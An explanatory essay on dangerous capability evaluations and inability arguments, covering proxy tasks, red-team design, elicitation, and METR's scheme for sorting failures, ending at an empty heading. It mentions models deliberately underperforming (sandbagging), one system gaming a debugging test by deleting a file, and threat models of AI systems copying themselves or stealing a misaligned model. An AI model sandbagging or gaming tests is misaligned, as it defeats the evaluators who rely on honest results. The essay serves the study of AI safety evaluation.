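# Red teams and proxy tasks: when failure on a test shows that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability

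## What a failed test is meant to prove

Before releasing a new AI system, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Because they cannot stage a real attack, they give the system safer exercises, and when it fails these, they often conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. Researchers call such tests dangerous capability evaluations. They use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even with every safeguard removed.

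Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur attack the power grid. Its staff test the model on capture-the-flag exercises, a staple of security training in which the player breaks into a practice computer and retrieves a hidden string of characters. Marking is easy because the model either returns the right string or doesn't. The model fails almost all of the exercises, and the developer concludes that it cannot help an amateur attack the grid. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full argument of this kind for attacks on critical national infrastructure.

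Failure on the exercises shows that the model lacks the capability for a grid attack only if such an attack depends on the skills the exercises test. The developer must also have got the best performance it could from the model, and the model must not have held back. The model needs enough attempts to make bad luck an unlikely explanation for its failure. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack that somebody thought of, and only the model as it was on the day of the test.

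### Ability and tendency

A red team is a group that acts as an attacker to find out what harm a system could do or help with. Much red teaming of AI consists of tricking a model into breaking its own rules, but in an inability argument the red team works out how somebody could use the system for harm and designs the tests. These tests are proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable tasks that stand in for a dangerous one. Some harms can be tested more directly. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that a study of manipulation can test the model on human participants. But for an attack on the power grid, evaluators have to find a skill that the attack requires and show that the model lacks it.

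Getting a system's best performance on such a task takes work, which researchers call elicitation. It includes writing good prompts, supplying tools, allowing plenty of computation and fine-tuning the model (training it further on a narrow set of examples).

The finished argument usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a specified use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to catastrophic risks from AI. Under that paper's definition, the developer must show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use stays below an acceptable level, for example 0.1%.

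"Capability" needs more care. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes over a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The "if" separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write attack code has shown a tendency. It may be perfectly able to write the code, and someone who retrains it to stop refusing will find out. (The word "reliably" suits dangerous capabilities less well. An attacker who can retry at little cost may need only one success.)

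Clymer and colleagues explain the distinction with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, is in jail, or is strongly committed to the law, or if a credible head of security vouches for the diamond's safety. The infant case, which corresponds to the inability argument, is the only one that doesn't depend on locks, the robber's character or somebody's word. The argument is attractive because a developer who can make it doesn't need to show that the model's refusals will hold or that monitoring will catch every misuse.

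According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), AI developers were then relying primarily on inability arguments. But Clymer and colleagues expect that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, by economic value, would also have some of the dangerous capabilities. The developer of such a system would need a different kind of argument.

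### The six steps of the argument

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard form of the inability argument in six steps. The first, second and last steps depend on the red team.

1. The red team identifies strategies by which users, or the AI systems themselves, could cause the harm if nobody restricted the systems.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that systems unable to do the tasks would also be unable to carry out those strategies.
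3. The systems cannot do the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned them to do so.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at those tasks.
5. The systems will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the period of use, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is sufficiently competitive with users, and with the AI systems, at finding harmful strategies.

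Running the test bears directly on only the third step, that the systems cannot do the tasks. Evaluators observe only that the systems failed. Inferring inability from that failure relies on step 4, which uses fine-tuning to check for abilities that ordinary prompting has missed.

In the power grid case, step 1 might produce the strategy "an amateur asks the model to find flaws in the software that controls the grid", which step 2 turns into exercises in finding flaws. If the red team never considered that an attacker might instead use the model to talk an engineer out of a password, the developer learns nothing about that route from the exercises, even if the model fails every one. Step 6 is meant to cover this gap with a comparison between people, which scores on the exercises can't provide.

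Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will inevitably miss some routes to harm, so they ask for a *sufficiently* competitive team rather than a complete list. To meet this standard, the developer has to say who the likely attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be, and then argue that its own team is a match for them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly says that trusting negative evidence in any safety case requires a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the red team had good incentives and enough skill. Whether a developer's own employees can meet that standard depends partly on their independence.

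### Success and failure as evidence

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. The first, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security describes the second, "Cooling Tower", as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of technology used in power plants and factories. The model never completed it.

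AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* draws a firmer conclusion from the model's success than from its failure on "Cooling Tower". It concludes from the success that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. Seven of the ten attempts failed, but this does not weaken that conclusion. The failure on "Cooling Tower" does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range.

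The following month AISI reported, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. This doesn't prove that the April version could have done it, but a developer who had concluded from the April failure that the model would keep failing would have been wrong within weeks.

If a success is genuine and the model didn't just find the answer somewhere, it shows that the model has the tested skill, but not that the real attack would work. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system. A failure has far more possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, run out of budget, misread the instructions, refused, deliberately underperformed,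 or got stuck on a part of the exercise unrelated to the skill. AISI capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an older case that shows how large the gap can be. On one test of software exploitation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

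Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound. By October 2026, Mahran (2026) had called this a commonplace in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. The rule is correct but easy to overstate. Barnett and Thiergart claim that a failure provides no strong evidence of incapability *on its own*, and the other five steps of the inability argument are there to support it. They also grant that, where the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only need to find what people could get out of the system. Its full potential matters when the worry is a system acting by itself, which might draw on abilities that no evaluator found.

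Clean results can also be useful statistical evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts and compares two hypotheses: that the model produces harmful output at a given rate, or at half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run with no harmful output shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the factor is only 1.3. These figures concern how often a model produces harmful output, not whether it can. Where harmful output would be rare, Kaur gives a clean run almost no weight as evidence that the model is incapable of it, because a capable model would usually produce a clean run too. Likewise, failure on a proxy task is evidence against a capability to the extent that a capable system would have passed.

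### The conditional behind the test

That last clause is the premise on which the whole inference turns. Let D stand for "the system can carry out the dangerous strategy" and P for "the system passes the proxy task". The inability argument needs this conditional to be true:

If D, then P.

Evaluators use it in the form of its contrapositive, which is logically equivalent:

If not P, then not D.

If any model able to help an amateur attack the grid would solve the hacking exercises, then a model that fails them cannot give that help. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the same requirement, that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task.

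The argument doesn't rely on the converse, "if P, then D". A harmless system can pass, and many may. This is why a good rule-out test, which evaluators choose so that failing it shows the capability is absent, is normally easier than the dangerous task it stands for. Someone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 100, though lifting 20 proves little about lifting 100. An easy test causes false alarms, because harmless systems pass it and the developer then has to test further or argue for safety in another way.

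In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the feared strategy is that AI systems survive on the internet by earning money and copying themselves. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A system that fails this task seems unlikely to be able to earn a living online, but one that lived off stolen funds might never need an account. Barnett and Thiergart warn about such unanticipated alternative paths. They think evaluators could perhaps rule them out for human attackers, whose methods experts can study, but they see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might act in ways no human would.

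The conditional also requires more than correlation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes validating proxy tasks by how well they predict performance on similar tasks. For example, it suggests that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. A proxy that only just met this standard could be useful for forecasting but still be a poor basis for ruling out a capability, because a system could easily do badly on the proxy and well on the real task.

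"If D, then P" combines two links. The first, covered in step 2 of the argument, is that any system that can carry out the strategy can also do the proxy task. The second, covered in step 4, is that any system that can do the proxy task will pass when evaluators test it.

The first link breaks when the system really can't do the chosen task but doesn't need that skill to cause the harm. The second link can break in three ways. Poor elicitation, such as weak prompts, missing tools or a small budget, can leave the score below what a determined attacker would get. The model may also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Mahran argues that evaluators cannot rule this out by watching behaviour alone unless they assume the model is cooperating. Finally, there may be too few trials. A model that solves a task three times in ten will fail three attempts in a row about a third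 of the time, if the attempts are independent.

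## From a feared attack to a test task

To design a proxy task, evaluators work backwards from an attack. They list the strategies an attacker could follow, break each strategy into steps, and look for steps that no attacker could avoid. They turn those steps into exercises they can score and set a pass mark, above which they treat the model as dangerous. A mistake at any of these stages can leave them with a test that a dangerous model would fail.

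### Choosing which steps to test

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through such a derivation, starting from the decision the results will inform. In their example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be released. The official worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, but only in one jurisdiction and over the next year. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can ignore attacks on them.

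Gekker and colleagues then assume that the attackers are insiders, developers who work at the infrastructure they attack. Insiders can already program and know the system, so evaluators learn little by testing whether the model could help with either. Insiders also don't need to scout the network from outside. But they do need to get from their own computer to the more important machines, which security specialists call lateral movement, and an ordinary developer may well not know how. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose lateral movement as the capability to test. If they had assumed outsiders, they would also have had to consider how the attacker gets into the network.

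A step is useful for ruling out an attack only if every workable version of the attack includes it and the attacker can't complete it without the model. If the attacker can do the step alone, hire somebody to do it or buy a tool for it, the model's failure at that step won't prevent the attack.

More generally, Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on bottlenecks, the hardest parts of an attack, and capabilities that would let attackers work at a much larger scale. All three are sensible places to look for danger, but only failure at a true bottleneck can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that can't run a thousand attacks at once may still help with one, and attackers may find an easier way around the hardest part.

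Once evaluators have chosen a step, they need a version of it that they can score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes several kinds of test. Evaluators can question the model to find out what it knows, give it a scaffold and a practical task, or run a human uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help. Uplift trials are most useful when other tests leave it unclear how much the model would help a particular kind of attacker.

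Gekker and colleagues point out that under pass-or-fail marking, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but fails the last step scores zero. That may be fair if the worry is a model acting alone. If the worry is that a model could help a human attacker, it makes more sense to mark sub-tasks separately, because the attacker could complete the step the model got wrong.

Gekker and colleagues also warn against borrowing exercises that have little to do with the threat. Several evaluations have used puzzles from CSAW, a hacking competition, but some of those puzzles test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze. They can give false reassurance in a rule-out test, because failing one lowers the model's score without providing evidence about its ability to carry out attacks.

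Unintended shortcuts do less damage in a rule-out test, because they cause a false alarm and don't hide a danger. In one debugging exercise, an AI system had to output the same content as a certain file. It deleted the file, output nothing and got a nearly perfect score. Taking that score as evidence of debugging skill would overstate what the system can do.

### The power grid, from claim to pass mark

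Goemans and colleagues start from the general claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and work down to a specific test score. They divide attacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones that nobody has yet seen. They derive test tasks only from the conventional attacks, because nobody can list the steps of an unknown attack. For novel attacks, the developer has to watch for new methods after release and be ready to take the system offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could occur before the developer responds.

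For conventional attacks, they build risk models and specify each model's attacker, means and target. They rank attackers on seven levels, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about security. The attacker uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, which includes energy, water, transport, health and telecommunications.

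The developer has to show that the system can't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up, or anyone above that. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, or is a less skilled hacker for hire or an opportunistic criminal. Goemans and colleagues use "uplift" to mean that an AI system enables an attacker to work as effectively as one at a higher level.

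Next they split the attack into discovery (finding a flaw in software) and exploitation (using the flaw to get in or cause damage). Each has its own suite of capture-the-flag exercises. In the discovery suite, a model might have to identify which file contains a flaw and then locate the faulty code. The flaws range from known ones that come with a short description, to ones that existing software tools can find, to complex new ones that those tools would miss. The exploitation suite covers attacks on websites and on operating systems.

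The argument requires the system to stay below the pass mark on both suites. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that is poor at discovering flaws but good at exploiting them could still be dangerous. An attacker can look up many known flaws in public databases and could use the model to exploit them.

To set the pass mark, evaluators need a baseline, the score that people of a known skill level reach on the same exercises. Ideally, they have non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only internet search to help them. If they can't run this experiment, experts estimate the scores. The developer then reports whether the AI system scored higher than the apprentice baseline.

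Goemans and colleagues admit that people in a study may not be as motivated as real attackers or face the same practical limits. The comparison also has a small gap, because a system that scores the same as an apprentice has not scored higher and so satisfies the claim, even though the developer set out to exclude apprentice-level help. If the baseline is an average, a model that scores just below it is still as good as many individual apprentices.

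A larger difficulty is that the test may score the model alone, whereas the risk comes from a non-expert working with it. The two together may do better than either alone. For example, an analyst at a water company may know which machines matter, while the model can supply a way to break into them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends comparing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Goemans and colleagues also list human uplift experiments among the possible tests, but describe them as expensive and methodologically hard.

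A trial of this kind needs its own pass mark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a ratio:

U = (performance with the AI) / (performance without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the AI gave no help. If people can't do the task at all without the AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. The paper reviews published trials, including a 2025 Anthropic trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 in that trial was 2.5.

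Whether a ratio of 2.5 is too high depends on how well the unaided group performed. A rise from 2% to 10% gives a ratio of 5, and a rise from 40% to 80% gives a ratio of only 2, but the second group may be far more dangerous. An evaluator who wants to rule out harm has to look at final performance as well as the ratio.

Gekker and colleagues set a pass mark without comparing the model to people. In their insider example, the model counts as dangerous if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. They say experts should agree on the mark while designing the test, and that it should be clear enough for them to agree afterwards whether the model has crossed it.

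### The template's own objections

Goemans and colleagues raise two objections to this part of their own argument. Evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the system does badly, and total scores may not show what the system can do when it combines skills.

To illustrate the second objection, suppose half of the exercises in each suite concern websites and half concern operating systems, and that apprentices score 60%. One model finds and exploits every website flaw but no operating-system flaws. Another finds all the website flaws but can exploit only the operating-system flaws, all of which it exploits. Both score 50% on discovery and 50% on exploitation, so both fall below the apprentices' score. But the first model can carry out a complete attack on a website, while the second can't complete an attack of either kind by itself. To tell them apart, evaluators would have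 to look at results for each type of flaw or test whole chains of steps.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate how likely these objections are to hold by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to act as experts. On average, the simulated experts gave a 66% chance that evaluators would bias the choice of tasks under pressure and a 68% chance that total scores would miss real capabilities. This is weak evidence, because agreement among copies of the same model shows little more than that the model is consistent.

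A calculation in the same paper shows that if an argument has seven independent parts and all of them must hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. Similar reasoning applies to the five stages of task design, from the list of strategies to the pass mark. If evaluators were 90% sure of each stage, and the stages were independent, they could be only 59% sure that they had got all five right.

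### Necessary steps and correlated skills

Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. But they consider the tasks adequate only if a system's failure on them implies that the risk model is of no concern, which is a much stronger requirement than correlation.

Suppose that systems' scores on a proxy task and on the real attack follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. A system counts as dangerous if it is in the top tenth at the real attack, and it passes the proxy task if it scores above average. The test's miss rate, the share of dangerous systems that fail the proxy task, would then be about 16%. With a correlation of 0.25, it would be about a third. The miss rate would be zero if the proxy skill were necessary for the attack and the evaluators got each system's best performance.

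Results on AI tests also often correlate, even when the tests are meant to measure different capabilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. This may be because some models are better at most things. If so, a proxy task could predict hacking skill fairly well without requiring any of the skills that hackers use. The prediction would be least reliable for an unusual model, such as one trained narrowly for hacking.

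To find out whether a step is necessary, evaluators have to look at the alternatives to it. Suppose they know three ways for an outsider to get into a power company's network. The attacker can find and exploit a software flaw, trick an engineer out of a password, or buy a stolen password. Once inside, the attacker has to work out which commands will cut the power. The attack then has this form:

(exploit a flaw OR trick an engineer OR buy a password) AND operate the controls

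A model that fails the discovery exercises might still write the message that deceives the engineer. But every version of the attack includes operating the controls, so that is the better step to test, provided the attacker couldn't do it without the model. If no step is common to every version, the evaluators have to test one step from each, and the model has to fail all of them.

An attack may require steps that the model doesn't have to perform itself. Opening certain online accounts requires passing an identity check, for example, but an AI system could pay or persuade a person to do it. Outside tools can also perform some steps. If a cheap program finds common software flaws, a model only has to know how to run the program and read its report. Evaluators who test the model without the program would be testing a skill that the attack no longer requires.

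### Three proxy tasks put to the test

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the derivation with three examples, including the Mechanical Turk account. They don't claim that the tasks are ready for use.

| Feared outcome | Strategy | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists develop a bioweapon with AI | A terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions | Score above 50% on questions related to bioweapon development |
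| AI systems acquire destructive power on their own | The systems earn money and copy themselves on the internet until they are rich | Set up a Mechanical Turk account with a browser |
| AI systems steal a copy of a more powerful, misaligned AI system | The systems break into a laboratory's servers through the network | Find flaws in how a system checks who is logging in, given a list of relevant information |

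A dangerous model could fail the bioweapon questions because the pass mark applies to the average score across topics. Suppose the questions cover ten topics equally and offer four answers each. A model that knows one topic perfectly and guesses at the rest would score about 33%, well below the pass mark. If that one topic covers a complete method, it may be all a terrorist needs. Evaluators could reduce this risk by scoring each topic separately and looking at the highest score. They could also restrict the test to basic knowledge that every method requires, since a model without it could hardly write working instructions.

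The Mechanical Turk task is easier to bypass. An AI system could earn money on another site or by selling software, and it could buy an existing account or get a human helper to open one. It might also fail the task because of an identity check that has little to do with whether it could earn a living. A broader task, such as making a certain sum online by any lawful means, would be harder to set up and mark, but a system that could support itself would have fewer ways to fail it.

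The login task is easier than a real break-in because the model receives the relevant information in advance. This is an advantage, since a model that fails even with this help is less likely to succeed without it. But the task tests only one way of breaking in. An intruder could exploit another kind of flaw, or obtain a password by sending an employee a convincing message. To rule out a break-in through the network, evaluators would need tasks for these routes as well.

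A system that could carry out the strategy can therefore still fail any of the three tasks. Failure would be stronger evidence for a narrower claim. Failing the login task, for example, is good evidence that a system can't break in through a login flaw that it has to find by itself.

### Starting with the easiest attack

Evaluators can't test every risk model, so Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere.

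This reasoning assumes that abilities come in a fixed order, so that any system able to carry out a hard attack could also carry out an easy one. This is often roughly true of people. Someone who can break into a well-defended power company can usually break into a badly defended shop.

AI models follow the human order of difficulty less closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a model may do well at something people find hard and badly at something that looks simple. The report adds that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompt, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task. A model might fail at a basic fraud because it loses track of a conversation that lasts several weeks, yet spot a subtle flaw in thousands of lines of code within minutes. Evaluators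 who tested only the fraud would miss the more serious danger.

Human measures of difficulty can also mislead evaluators about which exercises are easy. One such measure is the time the first human team took to solve an exercise in a competition. Gekker and colleagues note that some cryptography puzzles take a long time only because a computer has to try a huge number of possibilities. A team may see the solution at once and then wait for the program to finish.

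The same problem affects human baselines, because the link between test scores and real skill in people may not hold for a model. When an apprentice scores 40% on a set of hacking exercises, evaluators can draw on experience of what apprentices can do at work. A model with the same score may have solved different exercises, and its other abilities may be very different from an apprentice's.

A model may help more with a difficult attack than with the easiest one. A novice may need help with every step, so a single weakness in the model can stop the attack, while an expert may need help with only one step. A model that is excellent at finding new flaws and poor at everything else might be useless to a data analyst but valuable to a professional who can handle the rest. Ruling out help to novices therefore leaves open whether the model can help experts. Gekker and colleagues distinguish attacks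 by people with no security background from attacks by experts who use AI to build weapons that only states could build before.

Evaluators can compensate by testing several risk models that demand different skills, not just the one that is easiest for humans. Gekker and colleagues recommend covering different types of flaw, programming languages and settings, partly because AI systems may improve suddenly in one area and not in others. They also want the exercises to overlap. Every exercise contains assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail one that a weaker model happens to pass. Evaluators can put more trust in a failure if the model also fails other exercises that test the same skill in different ways.

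### Checking the proxy itself

Barnett and Thiergart require success at the proxy to be necessary for the harm, and they want developers to state that assumption openly and justify it. They argue that for human misuse, evaluators would need to understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do.

Barnett and Thiergart apply the same standard to precursor capabilities, which are skills that developers expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But they say nobody can yet justify such an ordering rigorously. Both abilities might appear at the same time if they have a common cause.

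Breaking an attack into component skills creates a further problem, because models can learn from material they encounter while working on a task (in-context learning). Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a system that narrowly fails every component task might therefore reach the required level during an attack. So narrow failures on all the components are much weaker evidence that a system lacks the capability than clear failures are, though both count as fails under pass-or-fail marking.

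*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes a way to replace some of the expert judgement with measurement. Its example rates each task on 18 features: four about the thinking involved (such as complexity and time horizon), six about fields of knowledge (such as chemistry and programming), four about resources (such as tools), and four about risk (such as how easily others could detect the activity). A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, S, giving more weight to the features that matter most in the field.

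Researchers would then collect pairs of tasks, each with a proxy and a target, and measure the uplift from AI on both. They would use the results to estimate how the similarity of a pair affects the probability that its proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁S)))

Researchers estimate β₀ and β₁ from the data. A proxy counts as valid if uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target have a correlation of at least 0.25.

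In the paper's worked example, the proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to plan how to acquire biological materials that could have harmful uses. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the proxy is valid. This calculation is only a demonstration and assumes that β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59. With those values, even two tasks with zero similarity would get a probability of 0.68. The similarity formula also needs a fixed scale, because as written, doubling all the weights halves the score.

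The paper gives two standards for a good proxy. The main text sets the threshold at a quarter of the variation "out of sample", meaning in results the researchers didn't use to build the prediction. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. In the bell-curve example, the miss rate was 16% at a correlation of 0.5 and about a third at 0.25.

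A more basic difficulty is that the method needs measurements on the target tasks, which researchers can't safely make for a real bioweapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests first checking whether the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extending the findings to less similar ones. This is more disciplined than choosing a proxy by intuition, and it would expose proxies that predict nothing. But the last step, to the dangerous task, is still an extrapolation.

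High correlation is also the wrong criterion for a rule-out test. An easy task can be necessary for an attack and still correlate poorly with it, because nearly all systems pass the task and only a few can carry out the attack. The proposed standard could reject such a task, even though failing it would be excellent evidence of inability. A more direct check would be to choose target tasks that are safe to test and look for systems that fail the proxy but succeed at the target. Even one such system would show that the proxy skill isn't necessary or that the test didn't bring it out.

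The same distinction applies to evidence about real-world performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world settings. One reason, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), is that a specific failure can severely limit what an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps) achieves in practice, even as its overall benchmark scores rise.

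A developer who wants to rule out a capability is safer overestimating it, since an overestimate leads to false alarms. But if only one obstacle holds a system back, someone who removes it could make the system far more useful. Before treating a failure as evidence of inability, evaluators should therefore find out where the system stopped, help it past that point and see how far it gets.

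## Failures caused by the test and not by the model's limits

A model that can do a proxy task may still fail it because it refuses, lacks a tool, runs out of computing budget or hits a bug in the test. These obstacles may not stop an attacker, who can retrain the model, supply the tool or pay for a longer run. Researchers call it "under-elicitation" when a test result falls below what the system could achieve. A model can also score low by underperforming deliberately, but many shortfalls are accidents. Evaluators can often find the cause by reading the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model did.

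### Ordinary ways to fail

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model may refuse a hacking exercise because it looks like one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among large AI developers, therefore lists a check for whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic did this in its cyber tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model).

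Missing tools, like refusals, can make a model fail at a task it could otherwise do. Anthropic tested the model on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, without giving it search or bioinformatics tools. Scores were already so high that Anthropic no longer considered the questions valid for ruling anything out. If the model had done badly, the missing tools would have been one possible reason.

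Models also stop too soon. On simulated networks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to extract only part of the data it was supposed to steal. An attacker would notice this and tell the model to continue.

A scaffold can make an even larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four challenges that involved attacking several connected machines, and Anthropic reported that the model struggled to link the steps. But with Incalmo, a scaffold that handles the low-level commands, it stole all the target data in two of three large simulated networks. These networks differed from those in the four challenges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Anthropic also notes that Incalmo doesn't yet work outside these scenarios. Even so, an evaluator who had run only the four challenges would have underestimated how much of an attack the model could direct.

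Low scores can affect which tests a developer runs next. Anthropic skipped its hardest cyber challenges because the model had solved only 4 of 13 medium ones.

Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) consider a case in which each of nine features of an evaluation, such as its tools and scaffold, preserves 95% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent and multiply, 63% of the performance remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. They caution that the features interact in practice, so a strong scaffold may partly make up for a weak prompt. Readers of a published result often can't check for such handicaps. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

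According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, good elicitation improves a model's performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the computing power. A developer who tests a model poorly could therefore get a score typical of a much weaker one.

### How METR sorts failures

No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and form of fine-tuning. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published guidelines for scoring a model on what it could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all that work first. Evaluators begin with some basic elicitation, find out why the model still fails, and treat each failure according to how easily somebody could fix it.

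Evaluators need a development set of tasks for finding and fixing problems, and a separate test set for the final score. If they tuned the model on the test tasks, they might choose fixes that work only on those tasks, and the score would no longer show how the model does on unfamiliar ones.

Basic elicitation includes at least some fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools. The scaffold should let the model reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, evaluators should use the one that performs best.

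METR then divides the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | Example | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix or patch the failure, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Let the failure stand, after trying to improve the model on the development set |
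| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let any further failures stand |

Evaluators keep working on the development set until they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. They may stop earlier if they have addressed the five most important causes and keep finding new ones.

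The evaluators then run the test set and read every run that scored below the maximum. If a failure is spurious, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue from there, or count the run as a success.

A refusal or a software bug is easy to recognize as spurious. A bad habit, such as attempting an easier version of the task with most of the budget left, is harder to distinguish from a lack of ability. METR gives three signs that such a failure is spurious. An attentive non-expert could spot and correct the mistake. GPT-4 could learn to identify examples of it accurately. The model makes the mistake repeatedly and in the same direction, for instance by always assuming that tasks are easier than they are.

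The evaluators decide which failures to excuse, but a third party can check their decisions by reading the transcripts. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer then checks whether the failure remained for an acceptable reason. It may never have appeared on the development set, or the evaluators may have tried to fix it there and couldn't. A fix may have worked on the development set but not on the test set. The failure may also have remained after the evaluators addressed the five biggest causes.

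Accepting failures that never appeared on the development set leaves a gap. A developer with a narrow development set will discover fewer problems there, so more of the failures on its test set will be new, and it may leave those in the score unless they are spurious.

The scores can also show problems with the test. Success rates should fall as tasks get harder, so a low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If the total score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR regards this as evidence that the evaluators are gaming the test, because repeating runs is supposed to remove obstacles for the model.

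At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, but they don't have to prove that none exists. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and within a week find one that brings a large gain.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, or confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural and that the failures in them behave as expected. Evaluators could test this by sorting a model's failures, spending a few weeks trying to fix all of them, and seeing which kinds disappear. If many of the "real" failures disappeared too, the procedure would be producing scores that are too low. Until somebody does this, the procedure's main benefit is that evaluators have to give a reason for each failure, which others can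 dispute.

### Sorting a single run

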